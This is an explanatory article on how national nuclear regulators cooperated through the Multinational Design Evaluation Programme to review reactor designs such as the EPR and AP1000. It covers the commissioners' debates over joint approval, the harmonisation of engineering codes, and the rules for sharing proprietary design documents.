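# Joint review of new nuclear reactor designs under the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme

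## How reactor designs are approved and what the programme does

In the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP), national nuclear regulators compare their safety reviews of new reactor designs and share part of the work. The programme began in 2006 with ten regulators and had sixteen by 2017. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), a Paris-based body of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), runs its secretariat. Each regulator uses what it can from the others' work and then decides under its own law; the programme itself issues no licences. Its record is also of some interest outside the nuclear field. Governments that test the most capable AI models are in a similar position, with several public authorities examining one company's product.

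### Vendors, licensees and regulators

A vendor designs and sells the reactor. A licensee, usually an electricity company, holds the permission to build or run a plant and answers to the state for its safety. The regulator is the national authority that checks whether the design, the site and the company meet the country's safety requirements. At Olkiluoto 3, a Finnish plant that recurs throughout the programme's history, AREVA's reactor subsidiary led the building consortium and Siemens supplied the turbine side, while the utility TVO handled licensing with STUK, Finland's Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority (AREVA, 2006). TVO applied for the licence, although the vendor had most of the knowledge about the design.

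Approving a reactor design is narrower than permitting a plant. Regulators assess whether a reactor built to the design could meet national requirements, but the review does not settle who will build it or where. Site approval depends on factors such as earthquakes, flooding and the surrounding population. A construction licence covers one plant at one site, and an operating licence also depends on how the company built the plant and whether its staff can run it safely.

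Countries combine these decisions in different ways. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can certify a standard design by writing it into federal regulations, independently of any site. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, the application has to describe an essentially complete plant. A company that wants to build one then applies for a combined licence, which covers construction and, subject to conditions, operation. Its application can cite the certified design and an early site permit, and the NRC does not reopen questions it settled in those earlier proceedings. Before the plant may operate, the NRC verifies that the licensee has carried out a list of inspections, tests and analyses and met the acceptance criteria.

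In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Environment Agency review new reactor designs through generic design assessment. They start an assessment only at the government's request, and the companies that submit the design pay for it, according to ONR's *Why do we need new nuclear power stations?* Early assessment lets the regulators raise concerns before anyone has committed to build. If the design is successful, ONR issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation and the Environment Agency issues a parallel statement. According to the Environment Agency's *New nuclear power stations* (2025), these documents mean that a station of that design "should be capable of meeting" British standards. They do not give a right to build, and the operator still needs a nuclear site licence, environmental permits and planning permission. These assessments have taken years. ONR's *Guidance on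 assessment of new nuclear power stations* now sets an aim of two years, and new guidance is due in spring 2027.

Finland and France reviewed the EPR in the course of licensing particular plants. A Finnish project begins with an environmental impact assessment, after which the company can ask the government for a decision-in-principle, according to *Before construction of nuclear facility*, by the Finnish regulator STUK. The government also grants the construction and operating licences. According to STUK's *Operation of a nuclear facility*, STUK assesses safety and gives the government a statement on the application, and it can interrupt operation later if safety requires. For Olkiluoto 3, STUK judged on 25 February 2019 that operation would be safe, and the government granted a licence to the end of 2038 ten days later (Dalton, 2019, *Finland Government Grants Operating Licence For Olkiluoto-3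 EPR*). The roles were divided in the same way in August 2026, when STUK supported an operating licence for a spent nuclear fuel repository and left the final decision to ministers (Xinhua, 2026, *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository*). In France, the government authorises a plant by decree after hearing the Nuclear Safety Authority (ASN), and ASN then decides whether the operator may load fuel and start up.

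Regulators that pool their reviews cannot simply copy one another's approvals, because there is no common form of approval. An American design review can end in a federal rule, while a Finnish one ends in advice to the government about a single plant.

### The EPR and the AP1000

Two designs dominated the programme's early years. Both are pressurised water reactors, in which water under high pressure carries heat away from the fuel, but their designers took nearly opposite approaches to safety.

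The EPR is a very large reactor, producing roughly 1,600 megawatts. Framatome (for years part of Areva), Électricité de France (EDF) and Siemens developed it from earlier French and German plants. Like those plants, it relies on pumps and emergency power for safety, but it has more backup, with four independent emergency cooling systems that can each do the job alone. A double concrete wall surrounds the reactor, and beneath the reactor is a "core catcher", an area where molten fuel would spread out and cool if it escaped. The containment building is divided into two rooms, which lets staff enter the outer one while the reactor is at power. In the closure report of its EPR group, MDEP (2021) noted that this layout differs from that of many pressurised water reactors and needs a special system to promote mixing and heat transfer between the rooms in an accident. The regulators wrote a joint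 paper solely on that system.

Westinghouse's AP1000, at about 1,100 megawatts, relies on passive safety. After an accident, gravity, natural circulation, evaporation and compressed gas are supposed to keep the core cool for 72 hours without operator action or pumps powered by emergency generators. This removes a good deal of equipment, but it makes the design depend on a few unusual parts, including squib valves, which an explosive charge opens once. That is probably why squib valves were among the first three topics chosen by the regulators reviewing the AP1000. The other two were control rod drive mechanisms and civil engineering, where new features such as modular steel composite structures also raised questions.

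TVO's contractors began building the first EPR at Olkiluoto in 2005, and EDF followed at Flamanville in France in December 2007. Construction of the two units at Taishan in China started later, but they were the first to enter commercial operation, in 2018 and 2019. Olkiluoto 3 followed in 2023, fourteen years after the original target, and Flamanville 3 started up in 2024. Two more EPRs are under construction at Hinkley Point in England. Nobody has built an EPR in the United States. China built the first four AP1000s, at Sanmen and Haiyang, and two more entered service at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024.

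### Why several regulators reviewed the same design at once

A vendor wants to sell one design in many countries, but approval in one country does not carry over to another. Framatome asked the NRC for an early review of the EPR on 8 February 2005, when it was already committed to a plant in Finland. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Introducing the US EPR*, the company regarded the Finnish project as a selling point because it could show the complete design of a real plant.

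The NEA's *Multinational Design Evaluation Programme 2008 Annual Report* (2009) shows that six countries were at different stages with the EPR by early 2009. Finland and France were overseeing construction. The NRC had received an application for certification in December 2007, and four applications for combined licences already relied on it. Britain was assessing a version essentially the same as Flamanville's, Canada had just begun a pre-project review, and China had joined the group. Countries were also at different stages with the AP1000. The NRC had certified it in 2005, according to World Nuclear News' *Areva puts USEPR before regulators*, but was reviewing revisions to the design alongside licence applications for twelve units, while Britain ran its own assessment and China prepared to permit construction.

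Much of this work was duplicated, but regulators further along could help those behind. Nils Diaz, then the NRC's chairman, made this argument to fellow commissioners in a July 2005 memorandum, *Multinational Design Approval Program (MDAP), Stage 1* (Diaz, 2005). He wrote that the French, German and Finnish authorities had been reviewing the EPR for several years and knew its safety issues well. He asked for two full-time posts to organise the cooperation and thought efficiency gains would probably produce a net saving in later years. The commissioners approved the plan on 8 September 2005 (Vietti-Cook, 2005, *Staff Requirements*). It was the first stage of a more ambitious scheme for joint design approval.

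The regulators' different stages of assessment also caused problems. Looking back in 2021, MDEP listed this among the main limits on the EPR group. A subject that was urgent for one regulator was often of little current interest to another, and regulators whose assessments were less advanced had to attach caveats to what they signed.

### How the programme took shape

Ten countries and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) met to plan the programme in June 2006 and approved its terms of reference in September. The ten were Canada, China, Finland, France, Japan, South Korea, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, Russia and South Africa took part although they did not belong to the NEA. NEA (2006) announced that participation was open only to countries that had, or were likely to have, firm commitments to build new reactors in the near future.

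The same announcement set out three stages. In the first, the American, French and Finnish regulators would keep using one another's technical data on the EPR. In the second, regulators would look for common regulatory practices, and in the third, much further off, they would apply the lessons to the next generation of reactors. A one-year pilot project for the second stage compared how the ten countries license designs and oversee component manufacturers, concentrating on severe accidents, emergency core cooling and digital control systems. It ended in late 2007 with ten recommendations, chosen partly because they would need few resources. The regulators endorsed all ten in March 2008 and gave themselves two years to carry them out. A year later they extended the deadline to at least five years.

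The Policy Group, made up of the heads of the regulators, set the programme's direction and decided who could take part. Below it, the Steering Technical Committee, with senior staff from each regulator and a representative of the IAEA, approved the detailed work and supervised the working groups. The NEA's staff supported both bodies.

The regulators of India and the United Arab Emirates joined in 2012, followed by those of Sweden and Türkiye in 2013, Hungary in 2015 and Argentina in 2017. Sweden withdrew in 2019. That year, the Policy Group decided to close the programme in its existing form by 2022 because three of its design groups expected to finish their planned work. A smaller structure replaced it in 2022.

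### The working groups

Design-specific working groups did most of the work. Each was made up of regulators that were reviewing a particular reactor, preparing to review it or overseeing its construction. Three interested countries were enough to form a group. Specialists met in subgroups on subjects such as severe accidents. The table follows the NEA's *Multinational Design Evaluation Programme Phase 1 Summary Report 2006-2021*, except that the information on members joining and leaving the EPR group comes from that group's closure report.

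| Design and origin | Group formed | Regulators taking part, 2006–2021 | Status at the end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPR (France and Germany) | 2006 or 2008 (see below) | Finland, France, China, UK, US (to 2016), Canada (to 2012), India (from 2012), Sweden (2013–2019) | Closed |
| AP1000 (US) | November 2008 | China, UK, US, Canada, India | Closed |
| APR1400 (South Korea) | August 2012 | South Korea, UAE, US, Finland (left after 2015) | Closed |
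| VVER (Russia) | 2013 | China, Finland, Hungary, India, Russia, Türkiye | Continuing |
| ABWR, a boiling water reactor (US and Japan) | 2013 or January 2014 | Japan, Sweden, UK, US, Finland (left after 2015) | Moved to an NEA committee in 2018 |
| HPR1000, or Hualong One (China) | September 2017 | Argentina, China, South Africa, UK | Continuing |

Membership depended closely on countries' plans to build reactors. Finland left two groups after a fourth reactor at Olkiluoto was cancelled in 2015, Sweden left the EPR group when its project ended, and the NRC stopped attending once its EPR review was suspended.

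The NEA gives both dates for the ABWR group in the same report, and the gap between them is trivial. For the EPR group, the NEA says that it had operated since 2006, whereas MDEP puts its first meeting in January 2008. The American, French and Finnish regulators were already working together before 2008, and the American commission discussed topics for this first-stage cooperation in a March 2007 letter to the head of ASN (NRC, 2007). The group's chair dated the start of its regular meetings to early 2008 in *MDEP Activities and Accomplishments on Design Specific Working Groups* (Tiippana, 2011). So 2006 probably marks the start of the cooperation under the programme's name, and 2008 the start of the working group in its lasting form.

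Three further groups, all created in 2008, dealt with issues common to different designs. One coordinated inspections of the factories that make reactor components. Another worked on digital instrumentation and control, the computers and wiring that run a reactor and trigger its safety systems. It published 13 papers in which its members agreed on the methods and evidence they would accept.

The third group, on codes and standards, had the standards organisations compare the Korean, Japanese and French engineering codes for the most safety-critical pressure vessels with the American code. In the NEA's *Multinational Design Evaluation Programme 2009 Annual Report* (2010), the group concluded that full convergence was not feasible. It settled for "harmonisation", meaning that no substantial difference remained from the standpoint of safety. The standards organisations also agreed to work together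 to limit further divergence. In 2015 the Policy Group decided to concentrate on particular designs, and over the following years it passed the cross-cutting work to the NEA's standing committee of regulators.

### Who decides

The groups produced two main kinds of document. Technical reports compare national requirements or designs and explain the differences. Common positions record conclusions that the regulators in a group share. By the end of 2021, the programme had published 43 technical reports and 39 common positions.

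Since the programme was first announced in 2006, its rule has been that each country keeps its "sovereign authority over all licensing and regulatory decisions". In the procedure that the NEA described in 2009, a working group drafted a common position, the Steering Technical Committee endorsed it, and the Policy Group approved it for publication as a recommended practice. Even after the heads of all ten regulators had agreed to a text, no regulator had to follow it, and any that wanted to adopt it had to do so through its own country's normal process.

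## Choosing between joint approval and cooperation

The programme grew out of a more ambitious plan by Nils Diaz, who wanted regulators to carry out most of a design's safety review together so that many countries could accept the resulting approval. Within three years the regulators had dropped joint approval but continued to cooperate, because of arguments about how much authority a regulator can share and still answer for its decisions.

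### Diaz's proposal

Diaz set out the idea in a May 2005 white paper and called it the Multinational Design Approval Program. In the July memorandum to the other commissioners, Diaz wrote that regulators would complete "the largest and most technically challenging segment" of the safety review within a multinational framework. Each country would then use the result to support its own decision.

A presentation two months later, Diaz (2005), in *Multinational Design Approval Program for New Nuclear Power Plants*, divided the work into three stages:

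- Stage 1, "Transition and Formation", would use the technical part of the American certification process for designs that vendors had already submitted to the NRC or soon would. The regulator of the vendor's home country would contribute its expertise.
- Stage 2, "Consolidation and Initial Implementation", would begin after a year. Countries would move towards common engineering codes and quality assurance rules and would accept one another's oversight of component factories.
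- Stage 3, "Implementation and Expansion", was for Generation IV reactors, the advanced designs expected to follow the EPR and the AP1000. These would come to market fully approved, with acceptance in all the "signatory nations".

Diaz left every licensing decision with the national regulators. But the responsibilities reserved for them in the slides were mostly outside the design itself: siting, environmental assessment, legal questions and the inspection of construction. A regulator might have kept the formal power to reject a design while doing little of the analysis needed to use that power.

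The slides also listed six "cornerstones" on which regulators had to agree at the outset. Two were a basic set of technical and safety requirements and a shared view of how far to rely on fixed rules, risk calculations or measured performance. The others were what documents a vendor must submit, how fully a regulator must explain its evaluation, how to protect confidential information, and what staff and management a good review requires. For staff and management, Diaz wanted a standard at least comparable to the American one.

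Stage 1 required much less. The NRC's certification process would remain the legal framework, and foreign regulators would act as expert consultants, "similar to NRC contractors". The NRC's staff would use their technical advice but remain responsible for the conclusions. ASN and STUK had shown interest in joining the EPR review, and the Canadian regulator in joining the review of the Advanced CANDU, a heavy-water reactor. Diaz saw this approach as an extension of the NRC's earlier exchanges with foreign regulators on designs such as the ABWR, and the agency's lawyers supported it.

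### What the other commissioners asked for

The comparison with contractors worried both commissioners whose comments are on record. In his vote on Diaz's memorandum, Commissioner Merrifield approved Stage 1 and expected it to give the NRC's staff better access to technical documents and test data. But the NRC has legal power over its contractors. If the staff doubt a contractor's work, they can disregard it or cancel the contract, and they cannot treat a foreign government's regulator that way. Merrifield proposed reviewing all foreign work the same way and keeping the degree of reliance on it confidential as far as possible. Confidentiality might have avoided some diplomatic embarrassment, but it fits badly with a regulator's duty to explain its decisions in public.

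Merrifield also wanted the NRC to tell the public that foreign regulators would not make its decisions or write its position on a design. As conditions of the vote, the staff had to consult the industry, public interest groups and others, describe more precisely what foreign experts would do, and give the commission a schedule. They also had to work out Stage 2 in detail before seeking approval for it. Commissioner Gregory Jaczko shared the doubts about contractors and agreed to a trial only if the cooperation stayed within the NRC's existing international agreements.

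The commission's September 2005 decision on Diaz's proposal included most of these points. The commission told the staff to formalise the cooperation by letter under existing bilateral agreements and to seek comments from the Departments of State and Energy. The decision kept the phrase "expert consultants" but left out the contractors and Merrifield's suggestion about confidentiality. Its most important condition was that the staff evaluate any foreign contribution in detail before using it in a review. This limits how much work cooperation can save, because checking someone else's analysis is usually quicker than producing one but slower than accepting it unchecked.

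The regulators first cooperated in ways that did not require them to accept one another's approvals. According to ASN's *Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection in France in 2006* (2007), the NRC wanted to benefit from the French work on the EPR, and it signed a protocol with ASN in June 2006. ASN already worked more closely with STUK. It had appointed a Finnish expert to its standing group of reactor specialists in 2004, and it had inspected the early manufacture of the Finnish plant's reactor vessel and steam generators on STUK's behalf.

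### From "Approval" to "Evaluation"

The programme's name changed in the autumn of 2006. *Multinational Design Evaluation Program* (Reyes, 2007) records that an NRC staff paper of 1 September still had "Multinational Design Approval Program" in its title. The NEA's announcement of 9 November used "Evaluation" instead. Neither the staff paper nor the announcement explains the change, but the circumstances suggest a reason.

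By then the programme was no longer an extension of the American certification process. In September its Policy Group had elected André-Claude Lacoste, the head of ASN, as chair, and in October the NEA's governing committee had endorsed the agency's role as secretariat. The NRC could approve a design under American law, but a group of ten regulators meeting in Paris had no legal power to approve anything. Diaz's Stage 3 was to produce approved designs that the participating countries accepted, whereas in the NEA's version regulators would only use what they had learned to make Generation IV designs easier to license. The old name would have been misleading because the plan no longer included joint approval.

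### The pilot project

The one-year pilot that began that autumn examined the more ambitious question of whether countries could bring their requirements together. One working group compared the ten countries' licensing requirements for plants, the scope of their design reviews and the safety goals behind those reviews. A full comparison would have taken more than a year, so the group drew its wider conclusions from severe accidents (in which the core melts), emergency core cooling and digital control systems. For each, it looked at what vendors, utilities and regulators do in practice. A separate group compared how regulators oversee the manufacture of components, a narrower subject that technical experts could discuss directly.

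In August 2007, before the pilot had formally ended, NRC staff drafted conclusions for an October meeting of the Steering Technical Committee. Jaczko (2007), in *Multinational Design Evaluation Program (MDEP) Stage 2 Conclusions and Recommendations*, asked the commission to reject the draft. He objected mainly on legal grounds, because the NRC makes its regulations through a public process to carry out laws passed by Congress, and he thought this responsibility should not depend on other countries' practices. He also expected an attempt at international codes to take a great deal of time, raise liability and intellectual property problems, and add little or nothing to safety.

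Jaczko also argued that, under the programme, countries new to nuclear power might adopt a ready-made approval instead of building a strong regulator of their own. He added that shared designs and codes might well make reactors cheaper to sell, but that helping vendors was not the NRC's job.

The other two commissioners rejected the proposal in their votes on Jaczko's memorandum. Dale Klein, who had succeeded Diaz as chairman, found it "astonishing" that a colleague would suggest such a commercial motive, since the programme's main purpose had always been public safety. Peter Lyons agreed that the NRC should not promote nuclear power but denied that the programme did so. Lyons argued that regulators had long shared standards and guidance, and that sharing more would not prevent new nuclear countries from building competent agencies. Lyons also hoped that a design based on international standards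 would one day be widely recognised for its exceptional quality.

Neither reply dealt directly with the point about public rulemaking. The point probably seemed remote, because nothing in the pilot would by itself have changed an American regulation. But Lyons did insist on more detailed proposals, with their expected benefits and costs, before the commission authorised any further work. The commission made this a requirement on 5 October. The staff delivered the paper on 29 November, after the negotiations, although Jaczko had wanted one like it beforehand.

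That paper, by Luis Reyes, the NRC's most senior staff official, reported that the Steering Technical Committee had concluded in October that harmonised requirements were "not feasible in the short term", meaning for the reactor designs then under review. Reyes did not explain why, but timing was probably one reason. Vendors had prepared their applications to meet existing national rules, and each country would have had to change those rules through its own legal process while reviews were under way.

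This finding led the committee to reverse the order of Diaz's plan. His first cornerstone was agreement on technical and safety requirements, which would make a joint review possible. The committee proposed that regulators first cooperate on reviews under their existing rules. They would gradually align their practices for checking designs, and common requirements were expected to develop later.

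The ten activities the committee recommended fit this order, and none obliged a country to change a rule. Five were comparisons of codes for pressure-bearing components, standards for digital systems, severe-accident reviews, safety goals, and the use of operating experience. The other five were practical: inspecting manufacturers together, setting up working groups to review new designs, sharing lessons from construction, building an electronic library, and drawing up legal agreements for exchanging information.

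The three stages no longer served much purpose. The American, French and Finnish cooperation on the EPR, which had been Stage 1, could become one of several design-specific working groups. If regulators later wanted to work on Generation IV reactors, they could form another group. The committee therefore recommended merging the stages into a single programme. The NRC's commissioners had voted on Reyes's paper by 3 January 2008, according to the NRC's *Commission Voting Records (CVR) for 2007*. The Policy Group approved the new structure in March.

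### How far requirements converged

The group on codes and standards offers the clearest test of whether cooperation would lead to common requirements. An engineering code sets out how to design, make and test a component, and a vessel built to the French code may not satisfy a regulator that uses the American one. In its report on the programme's first year, the NEA expected that once regulators understood the differences, each could endorse other countries' codes in whole or in part. Lacoste (2011), in *Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP)*, told an American conference that by March 2011 the comparison covered vessels, piping, pumps and valves in the most safety-critical class. The standards organisations committed in principle to limiting further divergence, and the group later worked with industry to align selected requirements. Regulators did not get a common code, but they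 gained a reliable account of where the codes differed, which is useful when a vendor proposes a foreign component.

Regulators agreed on more in digital systems. The digital instrumentation and control group chose the topics of its 13 positions for their importance to safety and did not try to cover the whole field. These "generic" positions apply to any design and count as recommended good practice. A position on a particular reactor has a more immediate use. As Lacoste describes it, each regulator replies separately to its own applicant but takes the same position.

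The generic positions could also have an effect even if no regulator adopts them. The International Electrotechnical Commission and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, whose standards companies use internationally, agreed to consider the positions, though this does not guarantee that they will change their standards. If a position enters a standard, a vendor may design to it from the start, and regulators in several countries would then receive similar evidence.

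The regulators agreed on a structure for safety goals, which state how well a plant should protect people. Countries express these goals in different ways, and the pilot had recommended finding out how far they were equivalent. A sub-committee of the Steering Technical Committee then proposed a hierarchy, with one overall goal, high-level goals beneath it, and more specific targets derived from those. It based the hierarchy on defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection so that no single failure leads to a serious release. Regulators can apply the hierarchy to different kinds of reactor, but two countries using it could still set different targets.

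After fifteen years, the NEA concluded that the aim should be small, more realistic steps in specific areas, rather than making all requirements identical or writing one code for every country. By then the programme had become much better at explaining national differences than at removing them. The NEA reported that the comparisons had led some countries to consider updating their own regulations, but this fell short of the common requirements the committee had hoped for in 2007.

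In 2017 and 2018 the Policy Group moved the codes group and the digital group to the Committee on Nuclear Regulatory Activities, the NEA's standing committee of regulators. Some of the groups' work applied to operating reactors as well as new ones, so a permanent committee suited it better than a programme organised around particular designs.

### The industry's case for mutual acceptance

Vendors and utilities wanted something closer to Diaz's original idea. In January 2007 the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, set up a working group called Cooperation in Reactor Design Evaluation and Licensing (CORDEL). Its members saw repeated licensing as an obstacle to building the same reactor many times. That November, Anne Lauvergeon, the chair of Areva, said that starting again with each project was very costly and called for a "fast-track system" (World Nuclear News, *Calls for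 multinational licensing*, 2007). Supporters argued that if a few manufacturers built a few standard designs in series, plants would be quicker and cheaper to build, investors would face less risk, and safety would improve.

The World Nuclear Association's *International Standardization of Nuclear Reactor Designs* proposed a three-phase programme that would introduce mutual acceptance and eventually lead to internationally valid design approvals. The association later described mutual acceptance as regulators accepting a design certification issued by a recognised and competent authority elsewhere. CORDEL did not propose an international licensing body for plants. Its chair in 2007, Bob Brown of GE-Hitachi, said national authorities would keep sovereign responsibility for licensing.

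The industry's best example is the EPR. Claude Mayoral worked on the reactor's design and licensing in China, France, Finland and Britain and saw national design changes cause delays. In *Collaboration*, Mayoral asks why these changes were necessary and whether they improved safety. An article in Nuclear Engineering International also argues that harmonisation efforts, including those of MDEP and CORDEL, have not gone far enough, because reactors of one design still vary significantly between countries. These are the views of people with an interest in faster licensing, but the question about safety is fair, because a regulator that demands an expensive change should be able to say what risk it reduces.

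Separate reviews are also more likely than mutual acceptance to catch mistakes, provided that the reviewers share their findings. By early 2009, according to the NEA, the EPR group had found issues that one country had dealt with and others had not fully considered. A regulator that simply accepts an earlier approval inherits any mistakes in it and has less reason to look for them.

The legal obstacle is harder for the industry to answer. The NRC, for example, could not turn a foreign approval into a federal rule without following its own public procedure. Full mutual acceptance would require countries either to change their laws or to issue national decisions that merely repeated foreign ones. Regulators that did the latter would have to defend analyses they had not done, and could not order the foreign regulator to reopen its review if a fault appeared later. Merrifield's problem with contractors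 was similar, but it concerned one expert's advice rather than an entire approval.

The two sides disagree most directly about countries new to nuclear power. The World Nuclear Association thought standardised designs would make construction and operation safer, particularly in those countries, while Jaczko feared that easy approvals would leave them with weak regulators. Both could be right, because a country might import a well-reviewed design and still lack the inspectors to notice poor welding or the authority to shut down a badly run plant. Reviewing a design also helps a regulator's staff get to know the reactor they will oversee for decades. Mutual acceptance therefore looks safest between experienced regulators, although they are also the most able to review designs themselves.

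None of these objections requires every regulator to repeat every calculation. The NRC decided in 2005 that its staff could use foreign work after evaluating it, and the NEA found that common positions had spared regulators some additional assessment. The industry's later proposals are closer to this practice, known as reliance, in which a regulator uses part of another's assessment but makes the final decision itself. The World Nuclear Association's *A Framework for International Regulatory Efficiency to Accelerate Nuclear Deployment* proposes a stepwise approach in which one regulator could use all or part of another's review within its own process. It also recommends that governments support groups of regulators that review specific designs together. Britain and the United States moved in a similar direction with a 2025 agreement on recognising each other's assessments.

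## Sharing design documents that belong to a company

Regulators that wanted to use one another's reviews needed to see the underlying documents, most of which belonged to a vendor or a licensee. A company gives these documents to its own regulator because it needs a licence. It has no similar reason to give them to a foreign regulator, and it may have commercial reasons not to. The programme succeeded in getting regulators to discuss confidential designs, but it had much more trouble getting the documents shared.

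### The control-room exchange

One of the first exchanges concerned the EPR's main control room. TVO had submitted design documents for the Finnish plant to STUK, and STUK passed them to the NRC. The American staff reviewed them and sent back questions for STUK to consider, according to the NRC's March 2007 letter to ASN. The two regulators had also chosen fire protection and risk assessment as topics for sharing detailed design information. Under their procedure, one regulator would send its applicant's documents, the other would write comments, and the two would meet to discuss them.

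At this stage the documents went in only one direction, because the NRC had no EPR application of its own yet. It expected STUK to review the American documents once they existed. STUK still benefited, because it got a second set of questions about a plant under construction, and the NRC's staff could study an actual EPR control room at least nine months before their own applicant filed.

Each regulator remained solely responsible for its own review. STUK could set aside any American question it thought irrelevant, and the NRC had no decision to make about the Finnish plant. Neither had to trust the other's conclusions, so the arrangement was much easier to reach than the joint approval Diaz had proposed.

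Having only two regulators involved also helped. Regulators often exchange information under agreements between two countries. ONR's *Arrangement for the Exchange of Information and Co-operation in the Safety Regulation* is one such agreement, with STUK. The US Department of State's *Atomic energy* (2016) reproduces another, which the NRC and STUK signed in Vienna in September 2016. This approach becomes unwieldy in a large group, since sixteen regulators would need 120 agreements to cover every pair.

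### What the non-disclosure protocol requires

The programme's answer was a common protocol for members that lacked such agreements. The version in MDEP's *Multinational Design Evaluation Programme Terms of Reference* (2022) describes bilateral agreements as "the most efficient means" of exchanging proprietary information freely, but notes that some members still did not have them. Its main clauses are as follows:

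- Proprietary information means trade secrets of any kind, technical or commercial, that a member discloses for the programme's work and explicitly marks as proprietary. The definition leaves out anything public, anything the recipient already held without restriction or lawfully obtained elsewhere, and anything it developed independently.
- Only people with a "need to know" may receive the information. They can include staff of the technical support organisations that assist regulators. The recipient may not pass it to third parties without the prior consent of the member that disclosed it.
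- Members may use the information only for the programme's work and share it only within working groups that need it. A member that cannot comply must say so, and the disclosing member then decides whether to send the information anyway.
- If a law or regulation requires a member to release the information, it must tell the disclosing member first. The protocol encourages it to use whatever domestic law allows to keep the information confidential.
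- These duties continue after a member leaves or the programme ends.

The clause on legal disclosure gives a company limited protection because it guarantees a warning but no right to block disclosure, probably because a regulator cannot promise to break its own country's freedom-of-information law. The requirement that regulators say when they cannot comply partly makes up for this, since the regulator sharing a document can then withhold it before any harm is done.

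The protocol also gives control of a document to the regulator that supplied it, not to the company that wrote it. Vendors and licensees are not parties to the protocol. If a Chinese regulator wanted to show a Finnish licensee's document to someone outside the programme, it would need STUK's consent, and the licensee would have to rely on STUK to refuse. The protocol sets no penalty for a breach and no procedure for settling disputes. In practice the main sanction was probably that other regulators would stop sending documents to a regulator known to be careless.

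### The library

Members kept their shared documents in the MDEP Library, a password-protected website run by the NEA. MDEP's *Annual Report April 2019-June 2021* (2023) describes a general area open to every member and a restricted area for each working group's regulators. The EPR group's section, for example, held its meeting records and the slides and papers that members had discussed.

Information that members exchanged in meetings or through the library was generally for the participating regulators' use only. Much of it was not sensitive, but members had to protect anything the originator claimed was sensitive. A regulator that joined later got access to the library and took on the same duties. Regulators that have left can still use the library, according to MDEP's *Annual Report Covering Activities from July 2024 to June 2025* (2026), so it is important that their duty of confidentiality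 continues after they leave.

Under a separate communications protocol, working group members were to tell each other about new information on new reactors before making it public. If the French regulator was about to publish a problem with the EPR, for example, the Finnish and British regulators would have some time to check whether it affected their own plants before journalists or ministers asked about it.

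Regulators found the library useful but valued direct contact more. In a self-assessment, MDEP (2013) surveyed about 90 people, nearly all from its member regulators. Of the respondents, 41% found the library very useful, compared with 61% for meetings and 61% for emails with other members. Among other things, users wanted meeting presentations to appear sooner, documents to be easier to find and a clearer separation between final papers and working drafts.

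In a separate survey, some outside organisations asked for access to part or all of the library. The programme's leaders agreed to explore this, starting with regulators in another NEA working group on new reactors. At its final meeting, on 14 December 2021, the Policy Group agreed on how to handle requests from countries outside the programme. The NEA can release non-proprietary documents at its own discretion. For proprietary documents, it must either ask the originating country's permission or send the requester to that country. In both cases, it informs its standing committee of regulators.

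### What regulators shared and what they withheld

Regulators were most willing to share their own work. They exchanged their questions to applicants, advance copies of their findings and updates on each review. Respondents to the 2012 survey overwhelmingly thought that countries were using this material. Regulators also shared independent confirmatory analysis, the calculations that a regulator carries out or commissions to check a company's own. By the end of 2021, most national regulators were willing to give others access to this analysis, according to MDEP's *Phase 1 Summary Report 2006-2021*.

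The questions were probably more useful than they might seem, because a regulator's question shows where an experienced reviewer found the company's case incomplete, often without revealing the confidential details. Another regulator can then put the same question to its own applicant and receive the answer under its own law, so the original document does not have to cross a border.

The answers to regulators' questions are harder to share. The American and Chinese regulators discussed their AP1000 questions and answers with the rest of the working group, which began compiling them into a report in 2017. MDEP's *AP1000 Working Group Closure Report* (2021) notes that some of the documents were already public in the NRC's online archive, but members still asked to keep the compilation within the group. The regulators that cooperated on factory inspections restricted one of their reports in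 the same way.

Detailed design information was the hardest to share. In MDEP's *EPR Working Group Closure Report* (2021), the regulators conceded that they had reached their goal of better information sharing "only partially". Every member country classed some information as proprietary or confidential, and distributing it was too difficult even within the programme. This narrowed and slowed some of the group's work. For instance, the specialists who compared risk calculations could use the library only partially.

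The regulators got further by going to the companies. They invited EPR vendors and licence applicants to discuss selected topics and provide more detail, and with the companies' approval they could use some of the detailed risk data. This took more effort than downloading a file, and the companies decided how much the regulators could compare. But it secured the consent of the information's owners, which an agreement between regulators alone does not.

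Publication raised a further problem, because a vendor's competitors can read papers on the NEA's website. MDEP's *HPR1000WG Closure Report* (2026) records that the group reviewing the HPR1000 negotiated an agreement with the vendor, a joint venture of two Chinese nuclear companies. The group's papers would include only what readers needed to understand them, such as general testing methods, high-level results and non-proprietary design principles, and the group could redact or omit the rest. This seems a sensible compromise, although it means that outsiders cannot check all of the evidence for the regulators' conclusions.

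### Why access rules did not settle the matter

Even careful access rules could not remove differences in national law. MDEP observed at the end of 2021 that the terms on which regulators can share information vary between member countries. One regulator might need only to email the applicant before sending a document to a colleague, while another might need formal authorisation. The stricter country's rules then delay the exchange or prevent it.

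Export licences were another obstacle. Governments control the export of sensitive nuclear technology, and sending a technical document abroad can count as an export even when the recipient is a public authority. A promise of confidentiality does not remove the need for a licence, which often has to come from a part of government other than the nuclear regulator. So a vendor and two regulators might agree to an exchange and still be unable to go ahead.

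Companies also worried about how many people could read a file once it was in the library. MDEP replied that only participating regulators had access, and urged members to make sure vendors and licensees understood this. It warned that otherwise both regulators and companies might be reluctant to provide sensitive documents.

That reply probably did not reassure everyone. China, Russia and South Korea, whose regulators were all members, had reactor exporters of their own. Even a vendor that did not suspect foreign regulators of spying could still see a risk, because each additional reader made an accidental leak more likely. The restricted areas for working groups reduced this risk, since a document on the EPR did not have to be visible to all sixteen members. But the EPR group included China, which was developing the HPR1000 at the same time.

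### Learning about projects abroad

The EPR regulators also had trouble getting information about EPR projects in other countries. Licensees had good reason to follow these projects, but MDEP found that they could not share information about them with their national regulator, probably because the information did not belong to them. TVO, for example, might learn about a fault at Flamanville from EDF or Framatome in confidence, and STUK's authority over TVO did not extend to documents about a French plant.

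The vendor knew about every project, and the licensee might know about several, but a regulator could be sure of hearing only about those in its own country. If a component had failed a test abroad, the regulator might not know to ask about it.

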